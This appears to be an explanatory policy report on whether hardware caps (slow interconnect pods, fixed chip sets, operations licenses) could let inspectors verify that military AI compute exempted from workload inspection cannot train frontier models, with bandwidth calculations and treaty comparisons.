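# Hardware capability limits as verification for exempted defense AI compute

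## Exempted defense computing and what a hardware limit would verify

Most international agreements that researchers have proposed for advanced AI would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Each state would need to be able to check that the others are keeping to the limit. The obvious way is to inspect what the computers are doing, but military and intelligence agencies would probably refuse. One possible compromise is to let these agencies run whatever they like, in secret, on hardware that physically cannot train the most advanced models. Inspectors would examine only the hardware.

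"Exempted defense compute" is AI hardware that military or intelligence users hold and that an agreement exempts from workload inspection. A "capability cap" would limit the speed of this hardware's links, the number of chips in a cluster or the total operations the hardware may perform.

### Chips, links and training

AI models run on accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that performs about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision.

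Training creates a model. Chips process text, images or other data in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions, label images or write code.

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used to train models near the state of the art in mid-2025. An H100 running at half its rated speed would take about 64 years to perform that many operations. A thousand of them would take a little over three weeks, if they could work as one machine.

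That condition depends on the interconnect, the links over which accelerators exchange data. In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. The groups then combine their adjustments so that every copy is identical before the next batch. For a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes per adjustment, a full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second moves that in four seconds, while a link of one gigabit per second takes almost 27 minutes and leaves the chips mostly idle. Engineers can compress the adjustments or send them less often, and much of the dispute over bandwidth caps is about how much these methods can reduce the bandwidth that training needs.

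Inference sends much less data over the links. A written question and its answer amount to a few kilobytes. The model in the example would not fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so at least three chips would have to share it over fast connections, but separate groups of three would not need to exchange data. This is the reasoning behind a pod, a group of accelerators with fast links to one another and a deliberately slow link to everything outside.

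Scher and colleagues write that, with the algorithms of 2025, chips connected by low-bandwidth cables can do inference but effectively cannot train models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for a deliberately pessimistic case in which developers become able to train large models across scattered data centers with minimal loss of efficiency. A bandwidth cap would lose most of its effect if that happened.

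### Why classified sites would refuse inspection

Workload inspection means finding out which models, data and code a chip is processing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, treats this as a large part of the verification problem, whatever the exact rule. At a classified site, the models, data and code are all secret. Training data can reveal what a satellite or listening post can detect, code can reveal how analysts choose targets, and an inspector with enough access to a model might copy it.

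States believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure, a general difficulty that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Their study assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Scher and colleagues concede that such agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which may have nothing to do with AI. Other states worry about what that secrecy could hide. Scher and colleagues also point out that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see into military facilities. A government with a training run to hide would therefore naturally put it in one.

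Cryptography might let one side check the other's computing without seeing the data. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which a data center issues cryptographic commitments for the work its chips do. Each commitment is a short string that locks in a piece of data without revealing it. A neutral data center, which the parties build and guard together, later receives the real data, confirms that it matches the commitments and tests it against the rules. The other side learns only the result of these checks. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

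Even a finished version would require a defense ministry to send classified material to a building that a rival had helped build. Capped hardware is attractive mainly because the ministry would not have to do this.

### Defense exemptions in existing AI law

Lawmakers have so far handled the tension by leaving defense out. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems sold or used in the Union, but Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity doing the work, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. *Recital 24* of the Act justifies the military part by citing the particular character of defense policy and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states.

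The boundary is less clear in practice than in the wording. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes how hard it is to distinguish national security from public security. An arms-control exemption would face a similar problem, since somebody would have to decide which data centers count as defense.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a human-rights treaty, has slightly different exemptions for national defense and national security. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions.

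Governments evidently expect such exemptions and know how to write them, but an exemption might undermine an agreement that limits training. The AI Act and the convention set standards for how AI systems affect people, so one state loses little if another state's army runs unregulated software. Under a limit on training, the exempted user may be the party everyone else is worried about. Nuclear safeguards offer a closer parallel, because they let states withdraw naval reactor fuel from inspection.

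### The bargain and its three caps

The defense user keeps its models, data and code private. In return, it accepts hardware that cannot carry out the prohibited activity, and it lets inspectors verify that limit.

A hardware limit would bring AI closer to older arms control, which relied on physical measurement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, had an identical first stage, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. A model's weights and code give off no such signal, but an outsider can measure the speed of a cable.

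A cap could take one of three forms:

- A bandwidth cap slows the links between chips, servers or pods, and an inspector would look at the ports, cables and switches and measure the fastest rate at which data can cross them.
- A cluster-size cap limits how many chips can work together, and an inspector would count the chips in each group and look for any connection to another group.
- A cap on total operations stops a chip after a set amount of computation unless it receives a new cryptographic permit, called an operations license, and an inspector would look at the record of permits and test that the chip halts without one.

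A cap on cluster size does little without a cap on bandwidth at each cluster's boundary, because a hundred small clusters with fast links between them are in effect one big cluster.

An operations cap has a different weakness, which is that it does not distinguish training from inference. As a rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, a word or fragment of a word. The 10^24 operations of a forbidden training run would therefore also be enough to produce about five trillion tokens of ordinary output, and a large intelligence agency that uses AI to read intercepted messages might plausibly want that much. The permits would also show inspectors roughly how busy the chips are, which some users would consider secret.

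### Military compute in the draft agreements

No government is known to have proposed this arrangement for defense users, and neither of the two detailed treaty drafts discussed here contains it. Its parts come from general proposals for verifying AI agreements.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is more explicit about armed forces. Article II of his draft obliges each state to prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP, with no exception for defense. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, and the reporting procedure would have to make it possible to detect secret facilities. Miotti leaves investigators' access to military bases to later negotiation.

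The training article in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not mention armed forces. It bans any training run above the threshold by a state or by anyone in its jurisdiction, so the ban includes the military. The agreement's technical agency could grant carveouts, such as the draft's examples of safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The list is open-ended, so a state could try to argue that a defense project qualifies. Every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

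Two paragraphs of Article VII in the same draft come close to the bargain. Paragraph 4 would let the agency restrict the bandwidth between chips, or their operating speed, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. Paragraph 5 would allow different verification at sites sensitive for national security, with more automated methods and less physical access for foreign inspectors. But the draft does not combine the two provisions to let a military site accept a slower network in exchange for not having its workloads inspected.

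In the commentary, Scher and colleagues hold that it would still be necessary to verify that military data centers are not doing dangerous AI work. Paragraph 3 requires the owner to switch the hardware off if the available methods cannot give enough assurance, so a ministry that turned inspectors away would have to shut down its data center.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a right of states, when other methods fail, to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. Under rules like that, the owner of a large, opaque defense data center would risk an attack even if the work there were innocent. The owner might therefore welcome a way to show that the facility could not carry out a forbidden training run.

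Help Net Security suggests the reverse of the exemption, a monitoring system limited to military AI. It would track how much computing power each participating country uses for military AI, much as inspectors now track nuclear material. Diplomats are at an earlier stage. The UN secretary-general published his first report on military AI in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin.

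### The objection to any exemption

Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". He argued that a sufficiently capable model would kill everyone, whether its builder was military or civilian. He also gave a diplomatic reason, that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He was tempted to make one exception, for narrow systems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

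A defense exemption also looks like a mistake whether or not training just above the threshold is known to be safe. If it is known to be safe, the threshold is too low, and every state will want to exceed it for its own important projects. If nobody knows whether it is safe, letting a trusted group exceed it is reckless.

This is a strong argument against letting armed forces train AI systems that others may not. The hardware bargain is different, at least on paper, because it exempts defense users from inspection but not from the limit. Yudkowsky's rule still holds if the cap works, but if it fails, the agreement will have created the loophole he warned about at sites that nobody is allowed to inspect.

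Even a working cap would become less restrictive as AI models need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 4 × 10^22 in three years. Both drafts let officials revise the thresholds, but a limit built into thousands of chips is much harder to revise than a number in a treaty, so designers would have to leave a generous margin at the start.

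The other difficulty is that a cap that permits inference does not limit what a finished model can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgment is less convincing now because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

### Four claims that must all hold

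For the bargain to work as advertised, four claims have to be true at the same time.

1. The cap prevents frontier training, meaning training at the scale of the most capable current models. The evidence includes a calculation for a 128-chip pod limited to one megabit per second, a 2026 experiment on working GPUs and a simulation of training across small clusters with slow links. There is also a real case: the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which its developer trained on Nvidia chips with reduced bandwidth for export.
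2. Nobody can remove the cap unseen. RAND's designs for chips that communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of partners, and for licenses that meter operations, bear on this, as do proposals for sealed accelerators. The closest precedent is the conversion of bombers and submarine launch tubes under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026.
3. Permitted missions still run. The test is to take the AI work that armed forces and intelligence agencies actually do and ask how much of it fits on a capped pod.
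4. No uncapped chips are present. This is a matter of chip accounting, and the naval fuel exemption shows how states have managed a comparable gap in nuclear inspection. Perfect caps on ten thousand accelerators would mean very little if ten thousand ordinary ones stood in the next hall.

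## RAND's fixed set of chips and licenses that meter operations

Two designs for capped chips came out of American export policy. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China and asked the public for ideas for features that might exempt a chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes the request for "hardware-based technical solutions that create the ability to limit training" of powerful models.

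In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another, and the operations license, which meters the operations a chip performs. A defense exemption would involve a similar trade, accepting limits on hardware in return for permission to use it. But a foreign company that wants Nvidia chips has little say over the terms, while a defense ministry could refuse them.

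### How a fixed set works

The manufacturer would choose the chips in each fixed set at the factory and assemble them into a pod. Each chip would carry a secret key that it could use to prove its identity without revealing the key. Before exchanging data at high speed with another device, a chip would verify that device's identity and check that it was on a list of the chip's partners. Traffic to any device outside the set would have to use a much slower link.

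The pod would sit in the owner's building, where the owner could try to interfere with these checks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest protecting them with a root of trust, a component the owner cannot rewrite, which verifies the chip's software. The chips would also test for additional chips in the pod and for altered firmware (the low-level software stored on a device), and would disable themselves if they found either.

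A cheat might need to compromise only a handful of these chips, because two pods training copies of the same model need to share only their averaged adjustments, which a few chips could carry. Data could also leave through PCIe, the connection between an accelerator and the ordinary processor in its server, and travel from there to another pod. That route is slower than a direct link, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to slow it further. Designers could hardly close it altogether, because the pod's own data and software normally come in that way.

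### Adjustable caps and their engineering problems

Chips in large clusters fail often enough to make a fixed set hard to maintain. If one in twenty failed each year, a pod of 80 would lose four, and the replacements would not be on the other chips' lists. The pod would shrink unless there were a secure way to add members, and anyone who could misuse that procedure could enlarge the pod. O'Gara and colleagues leave this as an open research question.

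RAND also describes an adjustable cap that replaces the list of partners. Chips still verify each other's identities, but each may connect to any authorized chip until it reaches a maximum number of partners or a maximum total bandwidth. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change the maximum. The chips periodically check the current maximum and reduce or shut off their communication if it has gone down. CNAS calls its similar proposal "bandwidth bottlenecking" and would let the exporter update the limits as AI methods change.

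Limiting how many chips each chip can connect to directly does not necessarily limit the size of the cluster. In a common method of combining adjustments during training, the chips form a ring and each exchanges data with only two neighbors, however many chips the ring contains. A useful cap therefore has to apply to the whole connected group, which is harder to measure. A network card or switch receives information only about the devices plugged into it. Cluster-management software covers much more of the cluster, but the owner might tamper with it cheaply, and suppliers differ in their software and network layouts.

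O'Gara and colleagues suggest encryption as a way around this. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and the regulator would limit how many chips received the decryption keys. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but its faster chip-to-chip links would probably need them too. Occasional random identity checks could replace full encryption but would be less secure. O'Gara and colleagues also leave open how large a pod should be and how fast its outside link should be.

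### How an operations license works

A license system needs a meter that counts the chip's work, a signed permit that states how much work is allowed, and a way to slow or stop the chip when the allowance runs out. Kulp and colleagues listed many things a meter could count, including running time, energy, multiplications and data transferred to memory.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, works out a simple version, which he hoped could be ready within a year, ideally as a firmware update for chips that customers already own. The process has five steps:

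1. The regulator writes a license for one particular chip, states the allowance and signs the license with a private key.
2. When the chip starts up, it verifies its firmware and looks in its memory for a valid, unused license.
3. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which sits in memory that the owner cannot modify.
4. It then runs normally while the meter counts.
5. When the allowance is gone, the chip looks for another license and halts if it finds none.

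A serial number stops the owner from reusing a license, because the chip rejects any number lower than the last license's. The chip can store several licenses to avoid interruptions. The chip needs no connection to the regulator while it runs, so an officer could carry the licenses into a classified building on a disk.

Petrie would meter clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they are easy to count and relatively hard to falsify. But cycles are only a proxy for operations. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the regulator would have to set the allowance for the faster mode. A meter that counted every cycle would also use up the owner's allowance while the chip waited for data.

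Some of the technology exists. Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions on its processors, and the H100 has counters for operations and link traffic. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers designed those counters for debugging and that software can reach them through the firmware. A later design by Petrie would spread small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off essential circuits. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

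Ansari classifies tamper-resistant metering as plausible but lacking a working prototype. He cites an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Deployment for a defense exemption might be faster, since only the exempted sites would need new chips.

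### What a total-operations cap would allow

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year. A thousand of them perform 1.25 × 10^25, more than twelve times the 10^24 threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

To keep 1,000 chips below the threshold, the regulator could give each of them slightly less than 10^21 operations a year. That is about 8% of what each chip could do. But the license names one chip and records nothing about the others, so the owner could buy 9,000 more chips with identical licenses and use all 10,000 for a training run of nearly 10^25. The allowance has to shrink as the number of chips that might work together grows:

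| Chips that could pool their work | Yearly allowance per chip | Running time at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.25 × 10^22 | The whole year |
| 1,000 | 10^21 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10^20 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 10^19 | 7 hours |

Even these annual allowances cap a training run's total compute only if the run ends within the year. Developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume later, so an owner could continue the run with next year's licenses. The regulator could prevent this only by making the allowance cover several years or by finding out what the chips had been doing, which would mean returning to workload inspection.

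How long the chips can run depends heavily on the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a figure of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. If the agreement set its limit there, then at 40% utilization 1,000 chips could run all year without reaching it, but 100,000 chips would still have to stop after six days.

The same allowance limits inference. A thousand chips sharing 10^24 operations a year could run a 100-billion-parameter model on about 27 million intercepted messages a day, if a message averages 500 tokens. That may be plenty in peacetime. But if a war began on January 1 and the ministry ran its chips around the clock at 40% utilization, it would use up their licenses on January 30.

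Buying more chips would not help, because under a fleet-wide limit of 10^24, a hundred thousand chips could process only as many messages in a year as a thousand, though faster. Metering the traffic between chips would not cleanly separate training from inference either, because a large model generates such traffic during both.

Fixed sets, if they worked, would allow far more computing than licenses. A set of 80 H100s at 40% utilization takes a year to reach 10^24 operations, so it needs no meter to stay below that threshold for the year. A ministry could own 1,250 such sets and run all 100,000 chips continuously on inference, doing 1,250 times as much work as the fleet-wide license allows. This advantage depends on the sets being unable to pool their work. O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralized training to weaken cluster limits much more than it weakens licenses, since a meter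 counts the same operations however the chips are connected.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives the two designs different jobs in export policy. Fixed sets would prevent unauthorized training, and licenses would enforce rules about who uses a chip and where. At a declared defense site, inspectors would already know the owner and the location, so the fixed set seems the better fit.

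### Who holds the signing key

Whoever signs the licenses decides whether the chips run. If the ministry's own government holds the signing key, it can issue unlimited licenses, so the cap gives no one else any assurance. A rival government or international agency that holds the key can shut down military computers by refusing to sign.

For some advocates, the purpose of these licenses is to let governments halt chips already in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that a central authority approve or deny renewals, which would give governments "a controllable pause button." Militaries would have good reason to reject such chips for air defense.

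Suspicion of such a switch has already caused a diplomatic dispute. China's internet regulator claimed that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export rules, contained a remote kill switch, and demanded documentation. Nvidia denied the claim, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. With operations licenses, the treaty itself would describe the switch, so no country would need to allege that one existed.

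Nvidia opposes the idea, whoever the customer is. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in the chip that outsiders could have exploited. CNAS also treats the Clipper chip as a warning, but argues that a well-designed mechanism needs no secret monitoring or back door.

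That reply addresses secrecy, which would not be an issue in an openly negotiated agreement. It addresses less fully Nvidia's other complaint, that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. Anyone who stole the signing key could create valid licenses for every chip that relied on it. If the matching public key were stored in unchangeable memory, the regulator could not replace that key.

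Nvidia has been more flexible about checking where its chips are. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's cosponsors that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By December 2026 Nvidia required cloud operators outside the United States to run its verification tool and accept on-site checks, as Udinmwen reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). Neither limits what a chip can do, but together they are a reason to give less weight to an industry group's claim that something cannot be built.

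Several proposals would divide control of the key. CNAS says that licensing need not allow shutdown at will, and that issuing a license could require several governments and companies to agree. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes programmable limits for AI hardware, with rules that the parties set and update together by cryptographic agreement. One could imagine a license that needs signatures from two of three parties: the ministry's government, its main rival and a neutral agency. This would prevent the rival from stopping the chips alone and the ministry from extending its own allowance alone. But the neutral agency would decide every dispute between them, and a ministry might not trust it in a war.

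The ministry could instead receive all its licenses for the treaty's duration on the first day. No one could then shut down its chips by refusing to sign new licenses. But the other side would lose its ability to respond if it discovered cheating, and the ministry could use ten years' worth of operations on one enormous training run. Making the ministry's supply of licenses more secure therefore weakens the protection they give everyone else.

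A fixed set avoids the problem because it needs no permit after it leaves the factory, so no foreign official can switch it off. A ministry could keep using it through a war or after the agreement collapsed. But nobody can tighten its limits as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, three years from now 80 H100s could finish in two weeks a training run that takes them a year today. The parties would have to agree in advance to replace the hardware every few years, which is expensive but leaves the ministry in control of its machines between replacements.

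An adjustable cap would avoid that expense, but it would again give the regulator a way to disable the ministry's models. If the regulator lowered the cap to one chip, every accelerator would keep running, but any model that needed three of them would stop working. The treaty could require the ministry's signature for any reduction, but the ministry could then block a reduction that better training methods had made necessary.

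### Whether the limit would survive a government's attack

Rohlf (2024) criticizes the RAND and CNAS proposals and compares them to the copy protection on films and games. He argues that the mechanism would have to be nearly perfect, because a government could buy many chips, take them apart and try to steal the source code. Circuits on the chip are harder to defeat than firmware, but they take up space and are difficult to update. Firmware is cheaper and more flexible, but it tends to have the same kinds of bugs as other software.

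Rohlf's assessment depends largely on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If the attacker has to extract a different secret from every chip with special equipment, defeating 10,000 chips costs roughly 10,000 times as much as defeating one. If all the chips share a firmware bug, an attacker who finds it can defeat all of them.

CNAS accepts that existing protections are too weak against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chips, and calls for more research. Ansari proposes a lower standard, arguing that a treaty needs hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. This standard suits a defense exemption better than exports, since inspectors would return to the same declared machines and could check sealed enclosures around them. A ministry that wanted to stay in the agreement would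 also worry about getting caught.

But inspectors might miss a purely software attack. A firmware bug could let the owner lift the limit after one visit and restore it before the next without opening any enclosures.

Rohlf also objects that the mechanism offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it. In export control, that means all the accelerators in the world. Under a defense exemption, inspectors could at least check every chip at a declared site, but chips without the mechanism could still be hidden elsewhere.

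## A 128-chip pod limited to one megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already suggested 128 chips per pod and an outside link of one megabit per second, the two figures that O'Gara and colleagues left open. Their limit is built into the network equipment, so it would work with chips already in use, which RAND's fixed set would not. They offered the figures as an illustration and wrote that real limits would require extensive discussion with AI developers.

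The calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training in enough detail for outsiders to work out how much data the chips had to exchange.

### Why 128 chips

A pod should be large enough to run a big model but too small to train one in a reasonable time. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 812 gigabytes, so eight H100s cannot hold it, but sixteen can. Scher and Thiergart think larger groups of chips run such a model more efficiently, perhaps up to around 128.

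The pod size of 128 chips comes from Meta's training layout. For most of the training, Meta used 16,384 H100s in 128 groups of 128, and each group held a complete copy of the model. Each group's copy was divided by layer among 16 sets of eight chips, and the eight chips in a set shared the work of each layer.

A pod of 128 chips is therefore the same unit in which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. It has the memory and internal connections to train the model by itself, though very slowly.

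### From 131 gigabytes per second to one megabit

In each batch, every group processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, so all 128 groups together processed 16.8 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 4 × 10^19 operations per batch. Meta's chips each performed 400 trillion operations per second, so a batch took about 6.2 seconds.

At two bytes per parameter, a full set of adjustments is 812 gigabytes. Each group has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

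Running the finished model takes far less bandwidth than training it. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Scher and Thiergart start from Meta's figure of about 5,000 tokens per second for 16 chips reading text. A 128-chip pod, eight times as large, would read 40,000 tokens per second, which is 85 kilobytes per second. It would write more slowly, at about 8,000 tokens or 17 kilobytes per second. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as reading text.

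But a cheat would use low-communication training instead of Meta's approach. Each group of chips works alone for many batches before compressing and sharing its results. With DiLoCo, the best-known method, a model with 150 million parameters roughly matched ordinary training while sharing results only once every 500 batches. When another team tried it with 1.1 billion parameters, the model did slightly worse than ordinary training when sharing every 125 batches, and worse again at 500. Separately, researchers compressed adjustments 117-fold without harming performance, though only in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

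Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction in communication from less frequent sharing and another hundredfold from compression. Each pod would then exchange 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second. They admit that multiplying the two reductions is imprecise, and all of these experiments used models far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

The cap was meant to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. A hundredth of 13.1 megabytes is 131 kilobytes, which was rounded to 125 kilobytes per second. That is one megabit per second, since a byte is eight bits.

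| Activity of one 128-chip pod | Data in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 131 GB/s |
| Low-communication training, as allowed for in 2024 | 13.1 MB/s |
| **Proposed cap** | **125 KB/s** |
| Reading text | 85 KB/s |
| Writing text | 17 KB/s |

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which Meta's 16,384 chips could perform in about 67 days at the speed above. Under the cap, 128 pods using the low-communication method would need about 19 years. One pod working alone would need about 24 years, so connecting the other 127 would cut the time by only about a fifth.

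This result depends heavily on how often the pods must share updates. If they could train separately for 10,000 batches instead of 100 and learn just as well, the cap would no longer slow them down. Researchers have since simulated the problem with newer training methods.

### Splitting the layers between pods

A cheater could also give each pod different layers of the model, which is called pipeline parallelism. The first pod runs the text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next pod. Correction signals later travel back the other way. No pod has to send a full set of adjustments, so the traffic depends on the number of tokens and the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers.

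Scher and Thiergart imagine an owner who claims to be running 128 separate copies of a model but is training a single model 128 times as deep as Llama. They assume the model has a width of only 5,000, compared with Llama's 16,384, which makes cheating easier. At 16 bits per number, sending each token takes 80,000 bits, so a link of one megabit per second can carry 12.5 tokens per second.

Even if the cheater compressed the activations a hundredfold, the link would pass only 1,250 tokens per second, while Meta's cluster processed about 2.6 million per second. At the link's rate, training on Llama's roughly 16 trillion tokens would take about 400 years.

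Pipeline parallelism is therefore a poor way around this cap. It could become a better one, because some newer designs may allow much more compact activations. It also works better for larger models, because a model's width grows more slowly than its number of parameters.

### Loading a model through the slow link

The same link that blocks adjustments also slows installation of the model itself. A ministry would need 75 days to load Llama, at 812 gigabytes, onto a capped pod at 125 kilobytes per second.

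Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally gives the pod a normal link, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, loading the model would take 16 seconds.

This window is a weakness because a pod could use it to exchange adjustments. One full exchange every 48 hours averages 4.7 megabytes per second, almost 38 times the cap. The long wait between openings protects the limit. A pod training at Meta's pace would process about 28,000 batches in that time, far more than the 500 between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiments. The pods' copies of the model might drift too far apart to combine usefully.

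Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction. They suggest sending the model first to a server the inspectors trust, which would check it and pass it on. A window that allowed only inbound data would stop a pod from sending out its adjustments at high speed.

Even so, the slow link could carry 21.6 gigabytes out of the pod in 48 hours, more than twice the size of a compressed update. The owner could combine the updates elsewhere and bring the result back through the window as a routine new version. To catch this, the trusted server would have to examine the model, which is the kind of inspection the exemption is supposed to avoid at a classified site. Opening the window only once a month would be simpler. The pods would have to train separately for more than 400,000 batches between openings,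 and the schedule would cause little inconvenience if the ministry rarely changed models.

Thiergart has since worked on a similar limit for a different purpose, protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would physically limit the data leaving any enclave that holds a valuable model. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. According to the draft, this might make training across several sites infeasible, though one speculative option is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange adjustments on physical media once a day.

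Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. Much of the computing is inference to generate the attempts, which the cap does not slow. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem with synthetic data, which is model-generated text used to train other models. Capped pods could generate this text at full speed and send it to one pod for training. At 17 bits per token, the training pod could receive about 59,000 tokens per second, the combined output of seven other pods.

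### Whether permitted work fits through

The figure of 17 bits per token excludes the packaging sent with the text. Chatbots usually send their answers one token at a time, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the packaging at about 200 bytes per token. A pod writing 8,000 tokens per second this way would send 1.6 megabytes per second, about 13 times the cap. The owner could avoid most of this packaging by sending text in longer pieces, which would add a short delay.

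Faster inference is a more serious problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, might handle 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, the group would need 1.4 megabytes per second of bandwidth, more than 11 times the 2024 cap.

If a batch took ten seconds, ordinary training of the same model would need about 134 gigabytes per second in each direction. The 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for would lower this to about 13 megabytes per second. A cap loose enough for this inference would therefore slow illicit training only about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

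Better compression could recover much of the difference. Scher and Thiergart think it could shrink text to less than one bit per token, which would bring the inference traffic of these 72 chips below 100 kilobytes per second. Without better compression, either the ministry would have to accept slower inference or the other side would have to accept a weaker cap.

Images and video are harder to fit within the limit. A one-megabyte picture takes eight seconds to cross the link, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second when they generated images on working GPUs. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and watching the others more closely. Another option is to let pictures in but only text out. Pods that train together must both send and receive adjustments, so a strict limit on outgoing data alone would still slow their training.

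### What inspectors would see

Inspectors would count the chips in each pod, trace the cables and check the position of the switch. Cameras would watch the equipment between visits. Ethernet cables typically carry at least a gigabit per second, a thousand times the cap, so the slow link would need special equipment. Inspectors would also have to track where that equipment came from, in case the owner had installed a faster part that looked the same.

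Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such a cap as high and expect development to take less than two years, because most of the technology already exists.

Hidden links are a bigger worry than visible ones. The low-communication training in Scher and Thiergart's calculation needs about 105 megabits per second, and a 5G phone can reach around 500, so a small radio hidden in each pod might be enough to defeat the cap. They suggest putting every pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

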